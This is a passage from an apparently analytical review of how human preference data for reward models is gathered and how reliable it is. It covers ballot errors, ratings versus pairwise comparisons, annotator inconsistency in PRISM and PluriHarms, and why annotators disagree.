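If errors do cluster in particular places, they can bias the count. The Herbert Institute's *Addressing Increased Error Rates*, another reply from Utah Valley University, argues that discarding ballots is unlikely to change a result because the discarded ballots probably resemble the counted ones. Cormack's districts give some reason to doubt this, since a candidate popular in less educated areas would lose more votes than a rival popular elsewhere.

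Cormack's follow-up, *More Chances, Fewer Problems* (2026), applies the same analysis to the 2025 Democratic mayoral primary. Voiding had fallen substantially since 2021, and the link with education was weaker but still present. This is consistent with voters learning, although two elections with different candidates are weak evidence. San Francisco's overvotes also fell over its first three years of ranked elections, according to earlier research that Cormack cites. Pettigrew and Radley doubted that experience helps, because Alaska's error rate in its first ranked elections was lower than San Francisco's after more than a decade. Parry and Kidd rightly object that the two places differ in too many other ways. A comparison within one city, like Cormack's, is a better test.

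Equipment can also prevent errors. New York's polling-place scanners warn voters about an overvote and let them start again, and overvotes were more common on postal ballots. Some of voters' apparent skill at ranking may therefore come from scanners returning bad ballots.

### Ranking candidates in the order listed

A voter who ranks the candidates 1, 2, 3, 4 down the page casts a valid ballot, but the ranking may have nothing to do with their opinion of the candidates. Australians call this donkey voting. *Analyzing Ballot Order Effects When Voters Rank Candidates* (Atsusaka, 2024) estimated how common it was in Alaska's 2022 US Senate election.

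Alaska lists the candidates alphabetically in its first state house district, then moves the top name to the bottom in each new district. With four candidates, each of the four resulting orders appears in ten of the 40 districts. Among people who ranked all four candidates, Atsusaka compared how common each order was as a ranking in the ten districts where it matched the ballot and in the other 30. Each was more common where it matched the ballot, by 0.6, 0.6, 1.4 and 3.2 percentage points. Atsusaka concludes that about 0.6% to 3% of these ballots may be due to donkey voting, which means ranking candidates in the order they are listed.

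A purely mechanical habit should add about the same share to every order. The spread from 0.6 to 3.2 may mean that the groups of districts differed politically, or that people are more likely to follow the printed order when it is close to their own. Atsusaka describes the analysis as a demonstration of the method and leaves testing its assumptions to later work.

The habit appeared to be much stronger in an online survey of 354 Alaskans. Atsusaka asked them to rank the same candidates twice, with the names in random order each time. Someone with a firm opinion should mark a different pattern when the order changes. But 31% repeated their pattern in the House race and 37% in the Senate race, although only 3% and 1.6% had seen the same order twice. The straight diagonal, 1-2-3-4, was especially common. Some repeats would occur by chance, so these percentages don't directly measure the share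 of people who ignored the candidates.

Suppose voters are evenly split between two candidates, except for 3% who follow the printed order. The candidate listed first gets 51.5% of the comparisons, which could decide an election but amounts to a Bradley–Terry gap of only 0.06. If 30% follow the order, the figures are 65% and 0.62. Shuffling the names for each voter removes the advantage of being listed first, but the rankings that just follow the printed order remain in the data and make every real preference look closer to an even split.

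### From ballots to annotation

Annotation software can reject overvotes and skipped ranks, so developers should not expect 4.8% of their rankings to contain a visible error. However, blocking these marks doesn't necessarily remove the confusion behind them. When a voter marks two candidates as first choice, the ballot shows a possible tie, but if software rejects the tie, the dataset contains only a clean ranking. The remaining errors are valid marks that don't express what the person meant, like those in Palm Beach, and election rejection rates don't measure how common those are.

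Voting also differs from annotation. Most voters have heard of some of the candidates before they see the ballot, and can follow party labels for those they don't know. They may also rank strategically because they want to affect the result, whereas annotators usually have no stake in which response wins. Atsusaka's online respondents probably resemble annotators more closely than Alaska's voters do, which is a reason to take their higher rate of repeated patterns seriously.

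Developers can go back to an annotator and ask what a skipped rank meant, but election officials can't ask a voter because ballots are secret.

An instant runoff also uses much less of each ranking than reward model training does. If a voter's first choice reaches the final round, officials never consult the lower ranks, so a mistake there has no effect. A developer who splits a ranking into pairs trains on every pair, so a careless ordering of the two worst responses enters the loss in the same way as a considered choice between the two best.

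## The same answers judged by ratings and by comparisons

Researchers can test whether ratings and comparisons agree by having people rate two chatbot answers, having people choose between them, and checking whether the higher-rated answer is also the one people chose. In the first direct test on chatbot answers, the two formats disagreed on about 60% of pairs. If raters judged quality the way the loss functions assume, the formats would disagree only because of ties and mistakes.

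### Five hundred pairs and 26 raters

For that test, Bansal and colleagues took 500 pairs of answers written by Alpaca-7B, a small open chatbot, and hired 26 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Thirteen rated the 1,000 answers one at a time from 1 to 7. The other thirteen saw the answers in pairs and chose the better one or marked them equal. Four people rated each answer and four compared each pair, which gave 4,000 ratings and 2,000 comparisons.

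The researchers pooled three of the four marks for each item. They then converted the ratings into choices, so that the higher-rated answer won and equal ratings counted as a tie. This is the result for people:

| | People marked the pair equal | People chose answer 1 | People chose answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Answer 1 rated higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
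| Answer 2 rated higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The formats agree in the three cells on the diagonal, which add up to 40.6% of pairs, so they disagree on 59.4%. (The paper's text gives 58% for people and 59.4% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, but its tables have the two figures the other way round.)

Most of these disagreements are mild. In 45.0% of pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. In another 14.2%, people chose the answer with the lower rating. Both formats produced a winner in 41.5% of pairs, and in 65.8% of those it was the same answer, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

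The study's design made one-sided ties likely. About 80% of the ratings were above 4, and people gave many perfect 7s, so good answers had little room to differ. The comparison screen labelled its "equal" button "Use Sparingly". Pooling the ratings probably added more ties. Bansal and colleagues averaged three ratings and rounded to a whole number when they measured agreement between annotators. They seem to have done the same here, because unrounded averages would tie much less often. If one answer gets 5, 6 and 6 and the other gets 6, 6 and 7, both round to 6, even though the second has two more points in total.

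### How much disagreement is normal

People also disagree when they all use the same format, so the 60% mismatch is less alarming than it sounds. Bansal and colleagues measured this disagreement by comparing a fourth person's choice with the pooled choice of the other three. They gave a full point for a match and half a point when only one side said "equal", and the score was 62.7%. Under the same rule, the two formats score about 63% against each other (40.6% plus half of 45.0%). So changing both the format and the people produced roughly as much disagreement as changing the person alone.

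That is a low standard, though. Two unrelated sets of labels with the same shares of ties would score about 56% under the half-credit rule. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is only about 0.11 for the table above. The comparison also isn't quite even. The labels compared across formats each combine three people's marks, which should remove some individual noise, while the 62.7% compares one person with three. If format made no difference, the pooled labels should agree somewhat better than that. The half-credit figure therefore suggests that ordinary disagreement explains much of the 60%, but it doesn't rule out that format explains some of it.

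The study can't show how much of the mismatch is due to format, because no annotator used both formats. Any difference between the two groups of thirteen, such as stricter views on following instructions in one group, would look the same as an effect of format. Bansal and colleagues repeated the analysis with different random sets of three annotators, and the mismatch had a standard deviation of only 1.6 percentage points, but every set came from the same two groups.

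The paper lacks a useful control, a second group who also rated the answers one at a time. The closest substitute is a third format, in which people saw both answers and rated each from 1 to 7. The ranking from these ratings disagreed with the ranking from the original ratings in 58% of 500 pairs. This mismatch was about as large as before, even though the scale was the same and nobody had to choose a winner. The researchers suggest that people pay attention to different qualities when they see two answers together.

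Noise in the ratings could produce the same result. One person's rating differed from the pooled rating of three others by 1.08 points on average. Among pairs where ratings and comparisons each produced a winner, the two answers' ratings were 1.58 points apart on average when the winner was the same and 1.28 when it wasn't. With gaps that small, a new group of raters would often reverse the order. People who compared the answers were also more divided over the pairs with different winners, which again suggests that those answers were close in quality.

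GPT-3.5-Turbo both rated and compared about 42,000 pairs of answers, so using different people for the two tasks can't explain any mismatch. Its ratings and comparisons disagreed on 58.0% of the pairs, but only 8.9% were reversals. In a smaller check with GPT-4, a newer model, the mismatch was 50%. Format therefore seems to matter for these models, although many of the ties came from a rule that recorded "equal" whenever the model's choice changed with the order of the answers.

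Some of the human raters' explanations also point to a real effect. One instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question about two people, using the word "peeling". Neither answer contained a blank. Three raters gave the shorter answer 4, 4 and 5, and three gave the longer one 2, 1 and 2, mostly listing the rules it had broken. But two of the three people who compared the answers chose the longer one, and one of them liked that it had turned the task into a riddle. Someone rating a single answer can only check it against the instructions. When both answers fail that check, someone comparing them may choose the more entertaining one. This resembles the preference reversals that psychologists found with gambles. The paper's abstract mentions a case that went the other way, in which raters rewarded a denser answer and choosers preferred accuracy, so there is no simple rule about which qualities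 each format favours.

### When the test uses the same format as the training

The format people used to judge answers also affected which reward model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. Alpaca-7B then wrote 64 answers to each of 553 new instructions, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. People judged the selected answers against answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, either by comparing the two or by rating each one. The table shows how much each reward model raised the win rate above that of a random Alpaca answer.

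| How people judged the answers | Gain from the ratings-trained model | Gain from the comparison-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing them | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
| Rating them | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |

The researchers conclude that each way of testing favours the system trained in the same format. The results from human judges support this well only for comparisons. A win rate from 553 instructions is uncertain by about 4 points either way, so the ratings-trained model's 0.7-point lead when people rated answers (bottom row) means very little. The comparison-trained model's 5.9-point lead when people compared answers (top row) is more substantial, though still borderline. The human results therefore show an advantage for comparison training when people compare answers, but no clear advantage for either model when they rate them.

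Ties might explain part of this. A tie counts as half a win for each side, so a format with more ties pulls every win rate towards 50% and makes real differences look smaller. But more ties should also have shrunk the ratings-trained model's gain, which hardly changed.

The pattern is clearer with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge. In a follow-up with a different type of reward model, the ratings-trained system beat the comparisons-trained system 47.7% to 42.0% when the judge rated answers, but lost 43.9% to 47.3% when it compared them. This is less surprising given that GPT-3.5-Turbo had also supplied the training data, so each reward model had learned from its judgments in only one format. The researchers ruled out the loss function as the cause by converting the ratings into pairs and training both models with the same pairwise loss, which produced the same pattern.

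In this study, people who compared answers saw an 11.2-point improvement, while people who rated answers saw less than half of that. A developer who collects comparisons, trains on them and tests with more comparisons could miss this difference because the steps look consistent.

### When the same person uses both formats

In HelpSteer2-Preference, the same annotators rated two answers and then said which was better and by how much. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings, far closer agreement than in the Mechanical Turk study.

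But the study's design favoured agreement between the two formats. Annotators chose between the answers just after rating them, and someone who has just given two answers a 4 and a 2 is unlikely to prefer the second. The team also averaged several people's marks and removed pairs with wide disagreement. The 0.90 was therefore reached under favourable conditions and doesn't show how often the formats would agree if people used them independently.

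Wang and colleagues also report that when two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. They take this as support for their view that a five-point scale is too coarse. That is plausible, but the way they pooled the marks would produce many such preferences even if annotators had no real preference. The form had no "equal" option, so suppose these annotators clicked "slightly better" for one side at random. Three annotators would all pick the same side a quarter of the time, and any split would round to zero when averaged. With five annotators, at least three would always pick the same side, and because the team kept only the three most similar marks, every such pair would show a consistent preference.

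In *HelpSteer2*, the earlier paper on the ratings, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) started with three annotators per answer and added two more when the first three disagreed strongly, for an average of 3.41. If the comparisons had the same mix, with five annotators for a fifth of the pairs, annotators choosing by coin toss would still show a "consistent" preference in about 40% of pairs. Under the guidelines, annotators were also supposed to prefer the shorter answer when everything else was equal. Some of the 45.5% must reflect real differences in quality, but it is hard to say how much.

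The dataset is more useful for comparing what reward models learn from each format, since the prompts and answers are the same. The overall RewardBench scores, described earlier, were close, but the category scores differed more. The model trained on helpfulness ratings scored higher than plain Bradley–Terry on difficult chat comparisons (84.2 to 80.3) and safety (94.6 to 90.5), but lower on reasoning (95.8 to 97.9). Starting from the ratings model instead of the base model raised scores for all three pairwise losses by 1.0 to 1.5 points. Neither format is clearly better for training, and a developer who has both probably gains a little by training on ratings first and then on comparisons.

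### Changing the format or changing the person

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students in computer science judge 720 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. Each student rated single answers from 1 to 5 and, at another time and in a different order, compared the same answers in pairs, with an option for no preference. Two students judged each item. Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately left "quality" undefined in the instructions.

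This design makes it possible to compare a change of format with a change of person:

| What differs | Same result | One tie, one winner | Opposite winners | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format (same person) | 60% | 28% | 12% | 0.50 |
| Person (both rating) | 54% | 32% | 14% | 0.38 |
| Person (both comparing) | 59% | 22% | 19% | 0.40 |

In the full data, the two students agreed with themselves across formats at least as well as they agreed with each other within a single format. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that ratings and comparisons may measure different things, because they find agreement across formats weaker than agreement within a format. But it is weaker only after they remove the items on which the two students disagreed most. Removing those items raises the agreement between students almost automatically, and raises each student's agreement with themselves much less.

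They also point out that the items that divided people in one format mostly didn't divide them in the other. The overlap was only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. It would probably be low even if format made no difference, because with two people per item, a large disagreement depends heavily on which two people judged the item. The low overlap is therefore probably weak evidence that each format has its own difficult cases.

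Even so, students picked a different result for 40% of pairs when they switched formats. The format doesn't explain all of these changes, because people also change their minds when the task stays the same. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes ten people who repeated comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The figure was 74% where they had first marked an answer as much better and 59% where they had marked it as slightly better.

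That 68% baseline is close to the students' 60%, so format would explain only a small share of the mismatch. But the two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 68% leaves out pairs that people first marked as about the same and comes from a task about personalized answers. It also has a margin of error of roughly 11 points either way. A proper estimate would need the same people to judge the same answers twice in each format and once across formats, which none of these studies did.

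### Whether comparisons are more reliable

Developers often justify pairwise comparisons by saying that people make them more reliably. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020), a paper on evaluating chatbots, gives the usual reason, which is that a rating requires a person to keep the same standard from one item to the next, while a comparison only requires a judgment about the two items in front of them. In the paper, two researchers compared 400 pairs of conversations and agreed very closely (kappa 0.83). But they were experienced and were both answering one specific question, which conversation would make a user come back. They also did not rate the same conversations, so there is no agreement on ratings to compare with.

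Testing the claim requires studies that measure agreement in both formats on the same material. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts rate 150 Chinese paintings from 1 to 5 and then, after a two-day break, compare them in pairs. (They wrongly describe the Mechanical Turk study as using the same annotators for both formats.) In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had the same three professional translators judge each translation in every format. In the single-item format, the translators marked errors, which determined each translation's score. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021) compared the formats on computer-generated gestures.

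| Study | Material | Agreement when judging single items | Agreement when comparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | Chatbot answers | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Paintings | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Song and colleagues | Chinese to English translations | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Song and colleagues | English to German translations | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| *To Rate or Not To Rate* | Gestures | 0.14 | 0.23 |

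The rows use different measures, so only the two figures within a row can be compared. Comparisons do better in every row, but usually by very little. On chatbot answers, however, Dsouza and Kovatchev found higher agreement for ratings (0.48) than for comparisons (0.43) when they looked at the size of the scores as well as the winner.

HelpSteer2 fits the same pattern if ratings and preferences are compared at similar stages of cleaning. Agreement on helpfulness ratings was 0.465 when collection began and 0.791 after filtering, while agreement on preferences was 0.489 and 0.843 at the same stages. Wang and colleagues instead compare the 0.791 with the final figure for preferences, 0.878, which also reflects the removal of near-ties, a step the ratings did not go through.

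The experts' ratings of paintings show the response styles that comparisons protect against. Although every expert could look at reference paintings for each level of the scale while rating, their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their ratings that were 1s or 5s ranged from 10% to 81%. But the experts also differed when comparing paintings. Some never declared a tie, while one did so in about a quarter of comparisons.

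Seeing two items together may matter more than having to choose between them. Song and colleagues also tested a format in which translators marked errors in two translations side by side, without picking a winner. Agreement rose to 0.25 for Chinese to English and 0.36 for English to German, both higher than for plain comparison. When two Chinese to English translations contained the same error, translators marked it consistently 26.8% of the time when they saw the translations separately and 67.5% when they saw them together. Song and colleagues suspect that choosing a winner is harder because it forces people to weigh accuracy against style. If these results carry over to chatbots, a developer could get much of the benefit of comparisons by showing raters both answers and still asking them to rate each one.

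Comparisons can also take much longer than ratings. The painting experts spent about 7 hours in total on ratings and 108 on comparisons, because 50 paintings form 1,225 possible pairs and the researchers used half of them. One expert's comparisons took about seven hours and correlated at 0.86 with the whole panel's comparison ranking. Three experts' ratings took less than an hour and a half and correlated at 0.91 with the panel's rating ranking. On a fixed budget, it may therefore be better to add raters than pairs. Chatbots are different because a prompt often has only two answers, so one comparison replaces two ratings. In the gestures study, comparisons were about six seconds faster per page.

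People can also agree because they all respond to the same irrelevant feature. The clearest evidence comes from AI judges. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) rewrote the losing answer in pairs of chatbot answers to make it more confident, wordier or more flattering. The judges' preference then flipped in about 35% of cases when they compared the answers, but in 9% when they scored each answer separately.

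In another test, both answers followed the instructions equally well, so they should have tied. Depending on the model, separate scores tied in 85% to 93% of cases and comparisons in 2% to 7%. This makes ratings look more robust, but a coarse scale also hides small real differences. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports the same pattern in two OpenAI models. Their scores for competing answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10 on average, yet they kept picking winners, and on many close pairs the winner changed when the researchers asked again. Human raters may be less easily distracted, but a form without a tie option also forces them to pick a winner.

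Comparisons alone can't show how good the winner is, so Zhao and colleagues combined them with ratings. They took the order mainly from comparisons and fixed the scale using a few paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on. Two scoring methods then differed by an average of 0.16 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.28 when the scale wasn't fixed this way.

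## What audits of preference datasets reveal about disagreement

Most preference datasets can't distinguish disagreement between annotators from inconsistency by a single annotator, such as giving the same answer a 90 and later a 40, because each person judges each item only once. Suppose everyone prefers answer A, but each person clicks the wrong side 10% of the time. If four people judge each pair, about 34% of pairs will have a split vote. Split votes would be just as common if nobody made mistakes and 10% of people preferred B.

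Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in cases where one person had scored the same item, or nearly the same item, more than once. They found many large gaps between these scores in two public datasets and concluded that annotations often don't reflect a genuine preference. Some of the gaps they counted were reasonable, though, so the size of the problem is less clear than their headline figures suggest.

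### Repeated ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models. Each opening message drew up to four answers from different models, and the person scored each answer by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100 but did not show the person that number. The highest-scoring model then continued the conversation, giving two answers to each later message. Kirk and colleagues did not define a good answer because they wanted people to apply their own standards. They acknowledge that the slider adds some noise to each person's scores.

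In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the same 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100 by how harmful a helpful answer would be. Each end of the scale had an example, and the one at 0 was a question about the weather.

Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of prompts with similar meanings that the same person had scored. They called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the changes within raters. By this rule, 136 of 683 PRISM pairs (19.9%) and 240 of 673 PluriHarms pairs (35.7%) were inconsistent. They also report that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of their own pairs.

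The 19.9% and 56.4% figures seem to describe different sets of pairs. A robustness check in the same paper, with the same similarity threshold, found that 54.9% of 43,933 PRISM pairs were inconsistent. Many of these pairs may be different answers to the same message. Four answers to an opening message make six pairs, so 8,011 conversations could produce about 48,000 pairs. People should score different answers differently, so the 54.9% and 56.4% figures are weak evidence of inconsistency.

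The smaller set has the same problem. Of its 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical answers. In 44 of those 65, the same model had written both answers, and Ghafouri and colleagues based their classification on these 44.

### Four explanations for 44 cases

In one case, a user wrote "Hello" and got the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" The user gave this same exchange scores of 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the cases into four types, which they think should be treated differently.

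| Type | Likely cause | Example from PRISM | Cases | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no opinion to report | The greeting: 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
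| Measurement artifact | The rater misunderstands the task or doesn't read the answer | A model that only repeated the user's message: 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the form or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, sometimes an unsettled one | A model that agreed with a political statement: 63 and 85 | 1 | Train on it |

The 57% classified as non-attitudes is a share of the cases whose scores differed by at least 15 points, not of all ratings. The analysis leaves out identical repeats with matching scores, where most genuine preferences would be. The coding method also made some of the results likely in advance. The researchers asked whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about each exchange, then classified all 18 greetings and similar pleasantries as non-attitudes. They say that the type of content informed their decisions without dictating them. They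 also concede that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce identical scores, and that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently.

Ghafouri and colleagues treat repeated scores of the same reply as judgments from separate occasions, but PRISM's design suggests that some of them came from a single screen. After the opening message, one model gave two answers at a time, and a short message could easily get the same answer twice. In one case, a user thanked the model for its advice, and the same reply received scores of 100 and 50. The reply mentioned tips on investing money, so both copies almost certainly came from the same conversation. The person may have scored one copy and ignored the other. Four of the nine PRISM examples in the paper include a score of exactly 50, which an untouched slider would produce if it started in the middle.

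The greeting is harder to explain this way, because one model never gave more than two answers to a message. But the scores also decided which model would continue the conversation, so someone who wanted to talk to a different model might have given a good greeting a 10. Under either explanation, a reward model would wrongly treat the 10 as a judgment of quality, but the person could still have had an opinion.

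### Requests that were meant to differ

The PluriHarms prompts are less repetitive than they look, because similar prompts may have been written to differ in how harmful they are. Li and colleagues had a language model write eleven versions of each original request, from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept at most two versions per request.

The 673 PluriHarms comparisons come from only seven pairs of prompts, each scored by 90 to 100 people. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three of the pairs equivalent. In the other four, they expected one prompt to score higher. In one of these four, a prompt asking how a school records and shares students' grades had an average score of 28.4, and a prompt asking what personal details the school keeps about them averaged 51.1.

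These four pairs supply 392 of the 673 comparisons. In about 106 of them, the rater scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, as the researchers expected. The 35.7% figure nevertheless counts these as inconsistent, and they make up 44% of the 240 cases. About 113 comparisons had an unexpected gap of more than 15 points, either between equivalent prompts or in the wrong direction. That is 17% of the total. (The remaining 21 or so presumably differed by exactly 15 points. The paper's main text and appendix also define the categories differently, but only the appendix's definitions are compatible with a total of 240.)

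The three equivalent pairs provide better evidence. In 70.8% of 281 comparisons, the two ratings differed by at most 15 points. They differed by 16 to 30 points in 12.5% and by more than 30 in 16.7%. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

However, the 16.7% combines very different results. Gaps above 30 points occurred in 5.0% of comparisons for two questions about where Goldman Sachs executives studied, 22.2% for two about finding weaknesses in software, and 24.2% for the reactor requests. Nearly everyone thought the Goldman Sachs questions were harmless, so their scores were close to 0 and had little room to differ.

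One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and the other two pairs are debatable. One of the software prompts specifies that nobody will exploit the weaknesses, while the other asks for detailed steps. Yet the same researcher counted a stated wish to avoid harm as a real difference in a pair about self-injury. The two reactor requests had average scores of 79.6 and 64.7. A difference that large across 91 people suggests that many of them saw the same distinction, perhaps because the second request mentions maximizing power output, which sounds more like an engineering goal. Wording clearly affected some scores, but the rate for truly equivalent requests could be well below 16.7%.

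Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 people using reworded prompts. Two of them (about 13%) changed a score by 15 points or more, but the sample is too small to settle the question.

### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

To measure inconsistency for whole raters, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of a rater's scores within a theme}}{\text{expected variance of as many of that rater's scores picked at random}}$$

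A ratio near 1 means a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across random prompts. The more consistent half of raters scored prompts 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half, and the correlation between the ratio and a rater's average score was −0.65. The researchers conclude that inconsistency isn't ordinary noise, because less consistent raters also judge more permissively.

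A theme contains both mild and serious requests, so a careful rater's scores should vary within it. Suppose one rater scores five privacy requests 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, in order of seriousness, and another gives all five 95. The variance is 800 for the first rater and zero for the second. If their scores are equally spread across the whole dataset, the second rater looks far more consistent, even though only the first distinguished between the requests.

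The upper limit of the scale also causes a problem, because a rater who never scores below 90 can't break the 15-point rule. The ratio partly corrects for this by dividing by each rater's own spread, so someone who scores everything near 100 doesn't automatically get a low ratio. The correction fails when a rater scores every serious theme near 100 but uses the rest of the scale elsewhere. Strict raters would then tend to have low ratios, which could explain some of the −0.65 even if their opinions are no more stable than other raters' opinions.

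The paper's best-known result is that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. The appendix describes a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters and labelled a prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped 17 labels, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11. If the simulation covered all 150 prompts, removing the inconsistent raters flipped 11.3% of labels. The two results add up to 28 labels, or 18.7%, so the 18.6% figure may combine them.

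This filter removes half of the raters, not just a few unreliable ones. The 13.2-point difference is between the two halves, so dropping one half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points. Any filter that kept stricter raters would push some borderline prompts above 50. The flips show that the choice of raters matters in small groups, but they don't show that the remaining raters were right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

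Ghafouri and colleagues respond to the suggestion that people weren't paying attention by pointing out that inconsistencies persisted among raters who passed attention checks. Li and colleagues had excluded 8 of 108 participants for failing at least one of three checks, and the rest rated plainly harmful control prompts 92.0 on average and plainly harmless ones 6.6. These raters understood the scale, although three checks can't rule out lapses during 150 ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues also respond to the suggestion that a better noise model would solve the problem, arguing that their four types need different treatment. They accept that it is unclear how common the problem is in other datasets or how much it affects finished models.

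PluriHarms also contains evidence of stable judgments. GPT-4.1 predicted 50 of a person's scores with an average error of 19.6 points when given that person's other 100 scores, compared with 25.4 points when given the group's average scores instead. Part of this improvement could come from learning how high a person's scores tend to be, but past scores would help little if most were arbitrary.

A developer can measure inconsistency directly by showing annotators some items twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of items, with at least 20 others in between, and estimate that a 5% rate would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. Repeating items would not detect any influence that lasts through the whole job. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that sustained stress could shift what annotators reward, in the same direction for many of them at once, but offers no data yet.

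### Why annotators choose different answers

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied disagreement between people. They obtained the individual annotations behind two datasets that had released only combined labels. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. For the roughly 12,000 pairs in HelpSteer2, the researchers treated the higher-rated answer as the preferred one. They included the high-disagreement examples that the public version leaves out.

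In one audit of two preference datasets, a pair of answers counted as diverging if annotators preferred different answers and at least one preference was more than slight. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, as did 24% in HelpSteer2. Annotators had significant preferences on both sides in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

The researchers read samples of diverging pairs and identified ten causes of disagreement. These were the most common, and one pair could have several.

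| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mainly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |

In one example, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers were 356 and 53 words long. In another example, a user told the chatbot to pretend to be a database server. One answer described the server, while the other imitated its command line. Both are reasonable readings of the request, so annotators could disagree about the answers because they understood the user differently.

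Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotation errors. The table supports this only indirectly, because they inferred the causes from the text and did not ask the annotators. They also didn't code pairs on which annotators agreed, many of which probably differ in length and format too. As the opening example showed, a 10% rate of wrong clicks could split about a third of four-person votes. Pairs with significant preferences on both sides are better evidence of real disagreement, because a wrong click produces such a pair only when the annotator who made it also felt strongly.

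### How reward models score divided pairs

A reward model that captured disagreement would give similar scores to the two responses in a pair that divided annotators. Zhang and colleagues trained several models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested them on 500 held-out examples per dataset. The model trained on HelpSteer2's combined ratings scored the two responses an average of 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed and 0.86 apart when most annotators considered the pair tied. The average gap was 1.22 for diverging pairs and 1.34 for those with significant preferences on both sides. The researchers describe the scores for diverging and agreed pairs as similar, but the average gap for diverging pairs is about halfway between those for tied and agreed pairs. Even so, it is odd that the most divided pairs get larger gaps than diverging pairs in general.

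The gaps also did not help identify divided pairs. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a model ranked a random divided pair as more divided than a random other pair, where 0.5 is chance. Bradley–Terry models trained on majority labels scored 0.458 on MultiPref and 0.482 on HelpSteer2. Models trained on every individual vote were less confident but still scored below chance, at 0.438 and 0.489.

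They got better results with a model that estimates an average score and a spread for each answer, like the one Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed, but that also uses ties and strength of preference. It treats each annotator's judgment of a pair as a score difference drawn from a normal distribution. A difference within 0.5 of zero is a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 in either direction is a slight preference, and anything larger is a significant preference. Suppose A's average is 0.5 higher than B's. If the difference has a standard deviation of 1, the model predicts that 16% of annotators will significantly prefer A and 2% will significantly prefer B. With a standard deviation of 2, the shares are 31% and 16%. The model therefore learns a wider spread when annotators have strong preferences in opposite directions.

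This model scored 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, and predicted which answer people preferred about as accurately as Bradley–Terry. Another model, which predicts how many annotators will give each rating from 1 to 5, scored 0.648 on HelpSteer2. That is a real improvement, but these models would still miss many divided pairs.

### Choices that go against the principles

Disagreement also depends on how much freedom annotators have. Buyl and colleagues call annotators' latitude to decide which answer is better "alignment discretion". They measured it with 21 principles, such as being helpful and rejecting cruelty. For each pair of answers, GPT-4o judged which answer, if either, followed each principle better. The principles were in consensus if at least one favoured an answer and none favoured the other, in conflict if they favoured different answers, and indifferent if none favoured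 either.

Principles conflicted in roughly 15–20% of pairs in two safety datasets, the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. In those cases, annotators have to decide which principle matters more. Even when the principles agreed on a response, annotators chose the other one in 28.9% of HH-RLHF pairs and 14.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF pairs.

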